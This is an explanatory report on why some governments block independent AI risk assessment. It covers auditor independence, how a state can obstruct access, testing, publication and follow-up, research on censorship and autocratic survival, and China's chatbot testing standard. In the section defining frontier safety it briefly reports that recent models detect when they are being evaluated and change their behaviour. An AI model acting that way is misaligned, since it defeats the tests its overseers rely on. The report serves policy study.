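# Why some governments resist independent AI risk assessment as a threat to control

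## What independent AI risk assessment is and where a government can stop it

Independent AI risk assessment is the examination of an AI system's dangers by people outside the control of both its developer and the responsible government. The system can be a chatbot, a large model that might help someone build a weapon, or a program that a government agency uses to score citizens. Assessors try to find out what it does wrong, how often and to whom, and report their findings to others. Developers and governments also examine their own systems, usually with better access and more staff. As in accounting, the case for using outsiders is that whoever built or bought a system has something to lose if it fails the test.

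Some legislators have begun to write independent risk assessment into law. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks. In September 2026 California passed rules for recognising "independent verification organizations", although no company there has to hire one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists eight American laws and drafts of this kind. Other governments keep outside examiners away, or tolerate them for one kind of AI but not another.

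### What makes an assessor independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines evaluators as independent when they can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and their institution must last long enough to keep testing. Adan and colleagues had companies and well-funded foreign institutes in mind, but the definition applies to governments with little change, because a ministry can also own the data, pay the salaries and decide who publishes.

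The easiest parts of an auditor's independence to check are who appoints it and who pays it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest. A second team under the same management ranks above it, followed by a separate organisation that the audited party pays, as in most third-party audits of algorithms today. The highest rank goes to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. The scale applies equally to states, so an inspectorate inside the ministry that runs the system belongs near the bottom, even if its staff are honest.

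Even with a clean contract, an auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable result, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Many of the best-qualified people also hold shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. A university that hopes the state will renew its grant faces similar pressure to give a favourable result.

Access is harder to judge from outside, because an assessor can visibly take part in a test but control little of it. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and the three joint tests published by an international network of AI safety institutes, which are bodies that states set up or back to study and test advanced AI. In the July 2025 joint test, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the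 published record doesn't show Kenya running any models. Across the African projects, assessors who controlled a test's design were at most partly independent when someone else controlled the machines, money and model access. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition, and that documents can't show whether Kenya chose its role. Canada, a rich country, ran no models either. Still, the cases show how an assessor can lose independence without being censored.

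Independent evaluators also need the freedom to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators in their laboratories with access like that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. They propose letting companies protect trade secrets but not suppress material findings, and ending every evaluation with a public statement of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded and what the limits were.

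### Who does the assessing

Firms hired by developers usually have the most access to the system, but they also have the most obvious reason to please the client. AI safety institutes don't depend on the developer for their pay, but they answer to a government. That matters little when a British institute tests an American company's chatbot, but a great deal when an institute tests a system that belongs to its own government's police or army. The same assessor can therefore be independent for one system and not for another.

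Academics have more freedom in choosing their questions, but they often depend on others for resources. Several of the African projects ran on free credits from the companies whose models they tested. Rights groups and journalists seldom get direct access to a system. They work from leaked documents, public records and the accounts of people the system has harmed, and they are often the only ones examining how the state itself uses AI. A foreign government can afford a serious test and is independent of the government it examines, but it has its own interests, and a rival will assume the worst about them. International panels mostly review other people's research, so they depend on those people being free to do it.

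Much official assessment involves no outside assessors, and self-assessment is the normal arrangement in democracies too. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the EU's AI Act largely leaves providers to assess their own high-risk systems, except for AI in products that already need outside checks. American guidance likewise leaves federal agencies to test the AI they use, and only recommends that the testers be different employees from the builders.

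### Three things that go by the name "AI safety"

Officials, companies and campaigners use the same two words for quite different work.

Frontier safety concerns severe risks from the most capable models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The tester wants to know what the model *can* do, which is difficult even when everyone cooperates, because recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

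Content security means keeping AI output within the political and social limits a state sets. In China, it is officially part of "AI safety". Testers ask a chatbot about forbidden subjects and count the answers that break the rules.

Protecting people's rights from the state's use of AI concerns the government's own conduct, including whom it watches, scores, refuses or arrests with the help of AI. Testing the model alone won't reveal much of this. The Knight essay argues that harm comes from software, staff, rules and circumstances together, so even a well-made model evaluation can miss it.

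China shows how much the meanings of "AI safety" can differ. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes AI filters that remove social media posts in real time, and a monitoring system in Xinjiang that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores for the Uyghur population. Someone working on content security would count a post that slips through the filter as a failure, while someone working on rights would count the filter itself as the harm. A government can therefore welcome foreign experts to a workshop on AI and biological weapons, pay for thousands of content tests, and punish a person who asks how the police compute their scores. It may call all three activities "AI safety" in its speeches, so a statement that a government supports or opposes "AI safety research" means little unless it specifies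 which kind.

### Five steps, and a way to stop each

An assessment has five stages: access, testing, publication, debate and consequence. In a hypothetical case, a city uses a model to predict which welfare claimants are committing fraud, and investigators visit the people with the highest scores. A university team suspects that the model wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

To get access, the team sends the city a request naming its question, the model version and the records it needs. If all goes well, it gets the model (or at least the means to query it), past scores and the results of past investigations. The city can refuse, citing privacy, the fight against fraud or the software vendor's trade secrets, and any of these reasons may be sincere. It can also agree and then send late, incomplete files. Something like this happened in Michigan, where the state's unemployment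 insurance agency relied on an outside developer to answer data requests. Kalkar and colleagues recount that the agency failed to give the state's own Auditor General credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. If an official auditor can be obstructed this way, a university team certainly can. For such disputes between evaluators and companies, Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbiter with binding powers. When the state itself holds the data, the arbiter has to be a court or other body that can give orders to the state, and not every country has one.

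In testing, the team uses the model and the records to measure how often the model flags honest claimants. Suppose the city once checked several thousand claimants at random and so knows which of them were honest. The team runs the model on those files and finds that it flags 10 percent of the honest claimants born abroad and 3 percent of the other honest claimants. With 2,000 honest claimants in each group, that is about 200 false accusations against 60, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If each group had only 50, it would be five against one or two, which chance could easily produce. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues more generally that more data and computing power let an auditor test more widely and reach firmer findings.

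The city can ban the test through licence terms or a rule that only approved laboratories may run it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe commercial models already risk losing access or facing legal threats. But an official who wants a harmless result may not need a ban, because a small sample can produce one. So can a cleaned-up sample, which is why *Who Audits Whom* also asks whether the audited party could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing.

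At the publication stage, the team puts the error rates in a report that claimants, journalists and other researchers can read. The city can prevent this by classifying the result, and might argue that fraudsters would otherwise learn how to evade the model. It might also have written a right of prior approval into the data agreement months before, which would let it block the report. In either case, the team can't share the error rates with the public.

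Once the report is out, debate should produce an answer from the people responsible. Councillors question the head of the welfare office, and claimants come forward with their letters. Other statisticians check the team's work, since outside assessors make mistakes too. The city's bluntest response at this point is to punish the author, perhaps with a prosecution over the handling of data or a telephone call to the university about her job. The report stays in circulation, but the person best able to defend it stops speaking about it, and the next team will be more hesitant to do similar work.

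In the last step, the city decides what to do after the argument over the report. It can withdraw the model, retrain it, compensate people or explain why it will do none of these. It can also stop the process here by ignoring the finding, which doesn't require arresting anyone, and continue to issue scores as before.

Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens the idea that accountability needs information, debate and judgment. This section divides information into access, testing and publication because a government can block each of them separately. Rost's example is COMPAS, an American sentencing tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker keeps the method a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the method, yet it allowed judges to use the scores as long as these did not determine the sentence. Journalists at ProPublica got around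 the secrecy and showed that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Several jurisdictions have since restricted or withdrawn such tools, though nobody has the permanent job of investigating their errors.

Some of these blocks are more visible than others. The trial of a researcher makes the news, but an unanswered request for data almost never does. The absence of arrests therefore doesn't show that a government tolerates independent assessment, since it may have blocked assessors before they got far enough to be punished.

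### China, the Gulf, India and the EU on the democracy scales

China, three Gulf monarchies, India and the members of the European Union cover nearly the whole range of political systems. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) rates 179 countries and territories for 2025 using data from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that collects judgements from more than 4,200 experts. V-Dem's liberal democracy score runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and judicial and parliamentary checks on the executive. Within the EU, Hungary has the lowest score and Denmark the highest. *Countries and Territories* lists the scores that Freedom House, an American organisation, gives for political rights and civil liberties, normally out of 100.

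| Country | Liberal democracy score and rank, Nord and colleagues | Regime type, Nord and colleagues | Score and status, Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.04 (171st) | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 (167th) | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 (155th) | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Qatar | 0.09 (151st) | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
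| India | 0.26 (105th) | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
| Hungary | 0.32 (94th) | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free |
| Denmark | 0.88 (1st) | Liberal democracy | 97, Free |

A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive, while an electoral autocracy holds them but doesn't sufficiently ensure that they are fair or protect freedoms such as speech and association. Hungary is the only EU member classed as an electoral autocracy and the only one Freedom House rates below "Free". Of the other 26 members, 17 count as liberal democracies and nine as electoral democracies, which have free and fair elections but whose courts and parliaments constrain the executive less than those in liberal democracies.

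In a commentary in the same V-Dem report, four of the project's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between regime types "arbitrary" and warn that countries in one group may be quite unlike each other. Small differences in score also mean little. The gap between India and Hungary is 0.06, while the stated uncertainty is 0.034 for India and 0.039 for Hungary, so their order could well be wrong. The gap between India and China is far too large for their order to be in doubt.

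Some of the rated governments reject the ratings altogether. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that a country's own people should decide whether it is democratic, not "a handful of finger-pointing outsiders". India's government called an earlier "partly free" rating "misleading, incorrect and misplaced", according to Greater Kashmir's *Freedom House report 'misleading, misplaced': India*. They have a point, because both scales rest on expert judgement and outsiders chose the questions. But according to the V-Dem report, 61 percent of its expert coders were born or live in the main country they rate.

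## Why a public finding can threaten a government

A government can know for years that one of its systems makes mistakes and come to little harm until the public finds out. Political scientists have described four ways in which public findings can weaken a ruler. Citizens who have read the same report can act together, and they may stop believing that the ruler is competent. Foreign governments and campaigners can use the report to apply pressure. The people who produced it now have an organisation that they can later use for other causes. The studies behind these ideas deal with economic statistics, newspapers, social media posts and charities, not AI, so applying them to tests of a welfare model or a chatbot takes some guesswork.

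### What citizens know about each other

When a welfare model wrongly flags a claimant for fraud, she knows about the mistake in her own case but not whether the model made the same mistake with thousands of other people, or whether they are angry enough to act. That matters because protesting is dangerous in a small group and much safer in a large crowd.

Suppose a citizen gains b if she joins a protest that succeeds and loses c if she joins one that fails, and she puts the chance of success at p. Staying at home is worth 0. Joining is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(b + c). Say b is 1 and c is 4, because she could lose the benefits she lives on, or her freedom, if the protest fails. Then p has to exceed 0.8. If she thinks the chance is 0.6, joining is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so she stays at home, as does everyone else who reasons this way, however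 angry they are.

Now suppose a university team publishes the model's error rates and the newspapers print them. The claimant learns little about her own case, but she learns that the other claimants have read the same figures and know that she has too. If this raises her estimate of the chance of success to 0.85, joining is worth 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, so she joins. If the team had instead sent each claimant the figures in a private letter that didn't mention the other letters, every claimant would know just as much about the model, but her estimate might hardly change. A government that fears protest therefore has more reason to stop the publication than to stop the test. It can also deter her with harsher punishment. If that raises c to 9, she needs a 0.9 chance of success before she will join.

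Before *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* (2018), which deals with democracies, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland built a fuller model of this kind for autocracies. In the model, a leader is either good or bad at governing, and citizens can't see which. Each citizen sees her own income, which depends partly on the leader and partly on luck, and all citizens see the same official statistics. They then decide whether to protest, and the leader falls if enough do. Protesters in this model lose something even when they succeed, which changes the formula above but not the reasoning. Better public statistics make it easier for citizens to tell bad leaders from good ones, so bad leaders fall more often.

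The model also implies that if the public figures look good enough, nobody protests, not even people who believe from their own experience that the leader is bad, because each expects the others to stay at home. By the same logic, a ruler gains from publishing a flattering test of a state AI system, as well as from burying a damning one, provided people believe the flattering test. An outside assessor could make it more believable, which may be one reason governments that dislike independent findings still want experts who look independent.

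To test the model, the three researchers measured openness by whether governments reported data to the World Bank, using 240 economic and social series for 125 countries between 1980 and 2010. Among autocracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in openness was associated with a 40 to 50 percent higher risk that the regime would fall to a revolt or give way to democracy. Strikes and anti-government demonstrations were also more common in the more open autocracies. Coups were rarer, which fits the explanation because a few officers can stage a coup without a crowd.

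This evidence is suggestive at best. The link between openness and collapse was statistically weak, with p-values from 0.05, the usual cut-off, to 0.17, depending on which other factors the researchers included. They also expected poor economic growth to be more dangerous for open autocracies than for closed ones, and their estimates were in that direction but too imprecise to settle it. They describe their results as associations, not proof of a cause. The governments in the data also released the figures themselves, which takes trained statisticians, so some of those that didn't release figures may have lacked the staff to produce them rather than had something to hide.

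Hollyer and colleagues find that openness has the opposite effect in democracies, helping them remain stable. Voters who learn that their government is failing can wait and vote it out at the next election. Elections also show people how many others are unhappy, so they learn less about each other's discontent from a new report. An audit of a welfare model that might lead to a demonstration in an autocracy might instead lead voters in a democracy to remove a minister.

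### The claim to rule by competence

Many rulers who don't hold free elections justify their power by results such as economic growth, public order and reliable trains. Guriev and Treisman (2015) argue in *How Modern Dictators Survive* that modern dictators last mainly by persuading the public, "rightly or wrongly", that they are competent, and less through force or ideology. In their model, citizens can't observe competence directly, so they judge it from their own living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can try to prevent this by spending money on propaganda, censorship, the police or winning over the elite.

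The engineers and statisticians who can test an AI system belong to that informed elite, and the dictator's options all apply to them. A ruler can hire them into a state laboratory, stop them from publishing, drown out their results with better-looking official ones, or have them arrested. Hiring them is probably the least conspicuous option, and it also lets him read their findings.

How much a finding hurts a government probably depends on whose system it concerns and what the government has promised. If a leader has presented an automated welfare office as proof of modern government, evidence that the office makes false accusations also discredits the leader. A private company's faulty chatbot reflects on the leader much less, unless the government's regulator approved it.

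### What Chinese censors delete

A ruler who worries mainly about his reputation would presumably have criticism deleted, while one who worries mainly about crowds would leave most criticism alone and delete posts that could bring people together, even ones that support him. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines which of these China's censors do.

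In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software collected 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 Chinese websites. The posts covered 85 topics, from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. The software saved posts before censors reached them, then checked repeatedly for deletions. Censors deleted about 13 percent overall. The researchers had sorted the topics beforehand by how politically sensitive they expected them to be, but this predicted deletions poorly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17 percent on moderately sensitive ones and 16 percent on the least sensitive.

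The researchers then looked at 87 surges in discussion and identified the event behind each. They took the share of posts that censors deleted during each surge and subtracted the share deleted on the same topic at other times. When the event involved a protest, a person who had organised protests before or the kind of nationalist anger that had led to protests, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. It was −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. During the protest-related surges, censors deleted posts that supported the state as well as posts that attacked it. They even censored a false rumour, unrelated to the government, that the iodine in salt protects people from radiation. The rumour had set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

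One of the surges resembles a dispute over a risk assessment. People in Jiangsu province wrote about children with lead poisoning from battery factories, and about hospitals that refused to give patients their test results. In January 2011 villagers gathered at the factory to demand answers. Posts about these events were among the most heavily censored in the study, while an announcement of new rules on lead, which had not drawn a crowd, was among the least censored.

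Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of the censors themselves. The second rule makes it awkward to test some of the state's own AI, because a researcher who measures a content filter's errors is criticising the censors. The censors of 2011 mostly tolerated criticism of public services, which would include measuring the errors of a hospital's diagnostic software.

King and colleagues could see only what people had managed to post, not what keyword filters blocked in advance, what people decided not to write, or arrests. They expect the hidden discussions to include those the government cares about most. Their data also date from 2011, when censors read most posts by hand, whereas AI filters now remove posts in real time. And a signed university report full of data may worry officials more than an angry blog post.

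*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) reports a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals. Their answers suggested that censors tend to tolerate criticism of the government's performance but block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role, a distinction that is hard to see in deletion counts. Censorship became far more likely when a text contained both. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger study's finding that complaints about performance alone are fairly safe. A report that a welfare model wrongly flags 10 percent of honest claimants might therefore get through, but the same report might be blocked if it ended by demanding that the Party answer to independent courts.

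Deleting a finding has its own risks. Carrozza and colleagues point out that readers may take a post's disappearance as a sign that something important has happened. They also cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, which found that public dissent has continued to rise even as digital control has deepened. People who haven't been paid or whose water is polluted already know it without a report, and they can organise through friends and by word of mouth. Publication is one way citizens learn that others share their grievance, but it may not be the most important one in a country with this many protests.

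### Foreign critics

A public finding can also reach other countries, where governments can use it in negotiations and campaigners can use it to embarrass the ruler. *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) argues that autocracies are more sensitive to such shaming than democracies or mixed regimes. Where there are opposition parties and a fairly free press, foreign criticism adds little to what people already hear at home. In a closed country, an outside report may be the only detailed account of an abuse available. A ruler can respond by behaving better or by preventing outsiders from obtaining the evidence.

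According to *Naming and Shaming the Human Rights Enforcement Problem*, international publicity can encourage people at home to oppose the government. A leader who finds that opposition threatening then has a reason to crush it. Attention from abroad can therefore endanger an assessor inside the country as well as protect them.

Foreign criticism can also help a government. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues that authoritarian governments selectively pass on criticism that makes a human rights problem look like a quarrel between their country and another. He analysed Chinese state media reports and ran a survey experiment, and found that foreign pressure can leave citizens more satisfied with their government.

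Gruffydd-Jones found something similar outside an experiment. In July 2011 President Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom Beijing regards as a separatist. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* uses the timing of the meeting to study its effect on opinion in China, and finds that it made people more likely to believe their country was democratic. This doesn't contradict the finding that autocracies are sensitive to shaming, because that research is about how governments treat people, not what citizens think. But it does suggest that a ruler can tolerate a foreign report that sounds hostile, and even put it on the evening news. The same result from a respected scientist at home would be harder to present as an attack on the nation.

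A foreign finding about air pollution had a different effect in Beijing. In 2008 the US embassy put a monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles fine enough to get deep into the lungs. The city's reports left out these particles and often made the same days look much cleaner. Chinese internet users compared the two, and by late 2011 many were demanding official PM2.5 figures. Beijing began publishing its own in January 2012. That June a deputy environment minister told foreign missions to stop publishing theirs, but the embassy declined. By January 2013 China was releasing live readings for 74 cities.

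The order of events suggests that the embassy's numbers mattered, but it can't show how much, because Chinese campaigners and visible smog also put pressure on the government. This case should be applied to AI with caution, since people can't see the error rate of a police risk score as they can see smog. Still, the government adopted the measurement while objecting to the foreigners who published it, so it can't have been objecting to the information alone.

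### Organisations that outlast a report

Producing an independent finding takes staff, money, and contacts among lawyers, journalists and people harmed by the AI system. The group still has these after the report comes out, so one that began by testing welfare software can move on to policing or elections. A ruler may therefore object to the group even if he does not object to the report.

The best statistical evidence for this concerns foreign funding. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) examined laws on foreign aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 153 low- and middle-income countries, 39 of which adopted restrictions between 1993 and 2012. Some banned foreign funding for local groups outright, and others limited who could receive it and for what. The study used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance of an event in a given period.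 Multiplying foreign aid by about 2.7 (one log unit) raised the probability of a restrictive law by 6.7 percent. In combination with competitive elections, the increase was 11 percent.

*What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, published by OpenGlobalRights, explains why rulers target foreign-funded groups. Rulers like aid that passes through their own ministries, because deciding who gets it earns them deference. Aid that goes straight to civil society (organised groups outside government and business) makes those groups more independent of the ruler. Foreign-funded groups also tend to be well regarded abroad, their leaders know diplomats and journalists, and they uncover sensitive information. After a hard-fought election, the winners often see these groups as allies of the losers and use the moment to weaken them.

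That last step is an interpretation. Dupuy and colleagues observed aid, elections and laws, and inferred the fear from the timing. The effects are also modest, and the sample leaves out rich countries. But one finding bears on what outsiders can do. The risk of a crackdown was 12 to 15 percent lower where about three times the average number of international NGOs had registered. The researchers give the example of Kenya, where a dense coalition of local and international activists helped block a harsh funding law.

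Russia is a clearer case of a ruler who linked such groups to his own survival. According to *Assault on Civil Society*, Vladimir Putin believed that the West had used local NGOs and activists to orchestrate the "colour revolutions", the protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Russia restricted NGO activity by law in 2006, and in 2012 it began requiring groups that took foreign money and engaged in political activities to register as "foreign agents".

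Laws like these attract less attention than arrests. Chaudhry told a human rights commission of the US Congress that governments frame them as regulation, so they seldom provoke a backlash at home or threats to withdraw aid. She counted more than 100 countries with some restriction on foreign funding. Georgia now requires NGOs that get more than 20 percent of their funding from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Such a law can apply to a small AI research group that depends on foreign grants, even if no legislator had AI in mind.

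### Why rulers want bad news anyway

A ruler who silenced every critic would soon know very little about his own country, because the officials he relies on to run hospitals, collect taxes and buy software have an incentive to tell him that all is well. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that although dictators dislike free media, many tolerate partly free media because journalists help them check on their bureaucrats. A dictator who can live off oil has less need for a well-run bureaucracy, and therefore less need for journalists.

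Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, applies similar reasoning to China. In his model, reporters who investigate low-level officials improve the government and so help the regime survive, but they may also reveal that discontent is widespread and set off an uprising. Under some conditions, the regime does best to allow some of this reporting and adjust the amount to the level of social tension. When more information gets out that the regime can't control, for example over the internet, it may restrict the press further. AI models that anyone can download and test are a new source of such information, so their spread might lead a government to place tighter restrictions on the assessors it can still control.

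An example with invented numbers shows how a ruler could want an assessment and still forbid its publication. Suppose a report on a state AI system has a 0.1 chance of finding a fault that would do 100 units of damage, and officials could repair half of that damage if they knew about the fault. The report is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the ruler. Unrest would be a loss of 80 to him. If the report is published, the chance of unrest is 0.1, an expected loss of 8. If it is kept confidential, it might still leak and cause unrest, but the chance is only 0.02, an expected loss of 1.6. Publication leaves him 3 worse off than having no report, while a confidential report leaves him 3.4 better off. He orders the confidential report and forbids the public one, so his research budget alone would suggest that he welcomed assessment.

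This calculation assumes that a confidential report reaches the ruler intact. It first has to pass through officials who may have bought or approved the faulty system. In China, central censors have worried most about news that could threaten the regime, while provincial censors have tried to hide local bad news that could damage officials' careers. If officials withhold half of what the assessors find, the confidential report is worth only 2.5, and subtracting the risk of a leak leaves the ruler a gain of 0.9. If they withhold more than about two thirds, the ruler would do better not to commission the report.

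If the country is calm, secrecy may hurt the leader more than publication would. Suppose he would lose 20 from unrest instead of 80. The confidential report, with half its findings missing, is then worth 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 to him, while a public report is worth 5 − 2 = 3, since officials can't easily hide from him what is in the newspapers. He now prefers publication, at least for systems that lower officials run. When tension rises again, he will want to go back to confidential reports, and the rules may change for assessors who published freely in the calm years.

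The numbers could easily be different, and a ruler doesn't know them either. He has to guess how likely unrest is, partly from reports by the same officials. A government may also refuse because it lacks the staff to handle an assessment or has real military secrets to protect, especially if the inspectors come from another state.

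## China: state testing, approved experts and silenced critics

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to test it for forbidden content and file it with the government. State-backed institutes also study more severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, publishes risk ratings that name the models. But when the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Whether the government accepts an AI risk assessment depends mostly on whose system the assessor examines and who hears the result.

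### Who can get access

China's basic rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven central government bodies, including the police ministry and the main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm. Regulators can make the provider explain where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. Users may complain to the authorities, but the measures give universities, journalists and campaigners no right of inspection.

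In practice, a provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with a provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An application that runs on someone else's filed model needs only a local registration. The procedure usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. Providers had filed 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and 988 four months later, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Regulators were therefore handling nearly 50 new services a month. Since July 2026, a platform that hosts companion chatbots for more than 100,000 monthly users has also had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

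The filing system doesn't cover internal company tools, operations abroad or non-public work such as military research. It also doesn't cover a program that calculates risk scores for the police, because such a program isn't a generative service for the public. The Chinese state has given itself strong rights to access companies' chatbots, but these rules don't cover the systems it uses to watch its citizens.

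Outsiders can also test chatbots without asking permission, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. US government testers have done this with DeepSeek's models. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, said in October that they were "not the end of open weight". But nobody can download the monitoring system in Xinjiang, and to find out how often it wrongly flags people, an assessor would need records that only the state holds.

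### What the compulsory test covers

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set the pass mark that the 2023 measures lack. It came from TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. A national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. This standard, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

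| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
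| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so its builder can choose the subjects of the rest. To test the model, assessors ask it at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank and read its answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Software then checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions, with the same pass mark.

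A model could pass this test by refusing to answer anything, so the standard also tests refusals. Companies have to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Assessors try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first set and no more than 5 percent in the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that changes the subject when politics comes up should probably fail.

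The 90 percent mark applies to the whole test. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern ethnic hatred, a model could give a forbidden answer to all 50 and still score 97.5 percent on the full bank. That may be tolerable for biased or offensive answers, but it would be far too lenient in a test of whether a chatbot helps people make nerve gas, where one bad answer could be enough.

The standard doesn't require a nerve gas test, however. Its 31 risks do not include help with weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. An assessor might count a bomb recipe as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but companies don't have to test whether a model will provide one. Sixteen of the risks concern discrimination or personal rights, and European regulators would recognise most of them, but political content gets the closest attention. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden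 keywords and update it every week, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the "core values" group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

About 40 organisations drafted the standard. They include companies that have to pass the test themselves, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as several universities and a research institute of the police ministry. No rights group, union or consumer association was among them. The standard's translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear whether regulators can enforce its stricter demands in such a competitive industry.

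### Frontier safety, mostly by choice

Another TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, sets out China's official thinking about severe risks. It was first published in 2024 and is updated every year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0, which appeared in September 2025 and covers nearly thirty risks. That version warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in an emergency. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

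The framework isn't binding, but it can turn into binding rules later. Sheehan and Singer note that standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of version 1.0. But they find that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect this to change. Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, deals with AI, but AI Safety in China describes the revision as mainly a policy signal, with no new binding obligations for developers.

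Several Chinese institutes still test for severe risks. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises its work. In July 2025 CAICT graded how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handle computer code. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Some of its other tests are closer to content security. With the company Ant Group, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering and found sensitive material in 6 percent of cases, even though the final answer might look fine to a user.

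The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical skills. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares models on hundreds of tests. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Triolo argues that people who build such models understand them in ways that outside testers can't easily match. But the laboratory competes with the companies it might examine, and he sees little public evidence that it can demand access to their models before release. Neither the laboratory nor CAICT is independent by the definition in the first section of this report, but they could still find real faults in a company's model because they don't belong to that company.

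Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent the severe risks are. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

### Which results the public sees

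The 2023 measures require anyone who takes part in an official security assessment to keep confidential any state or commercial secrets they come across. The rule helps protect the company code and user data that inspectors see. It also means that an inspector who finds something embarrassing can't assume they may publish it.

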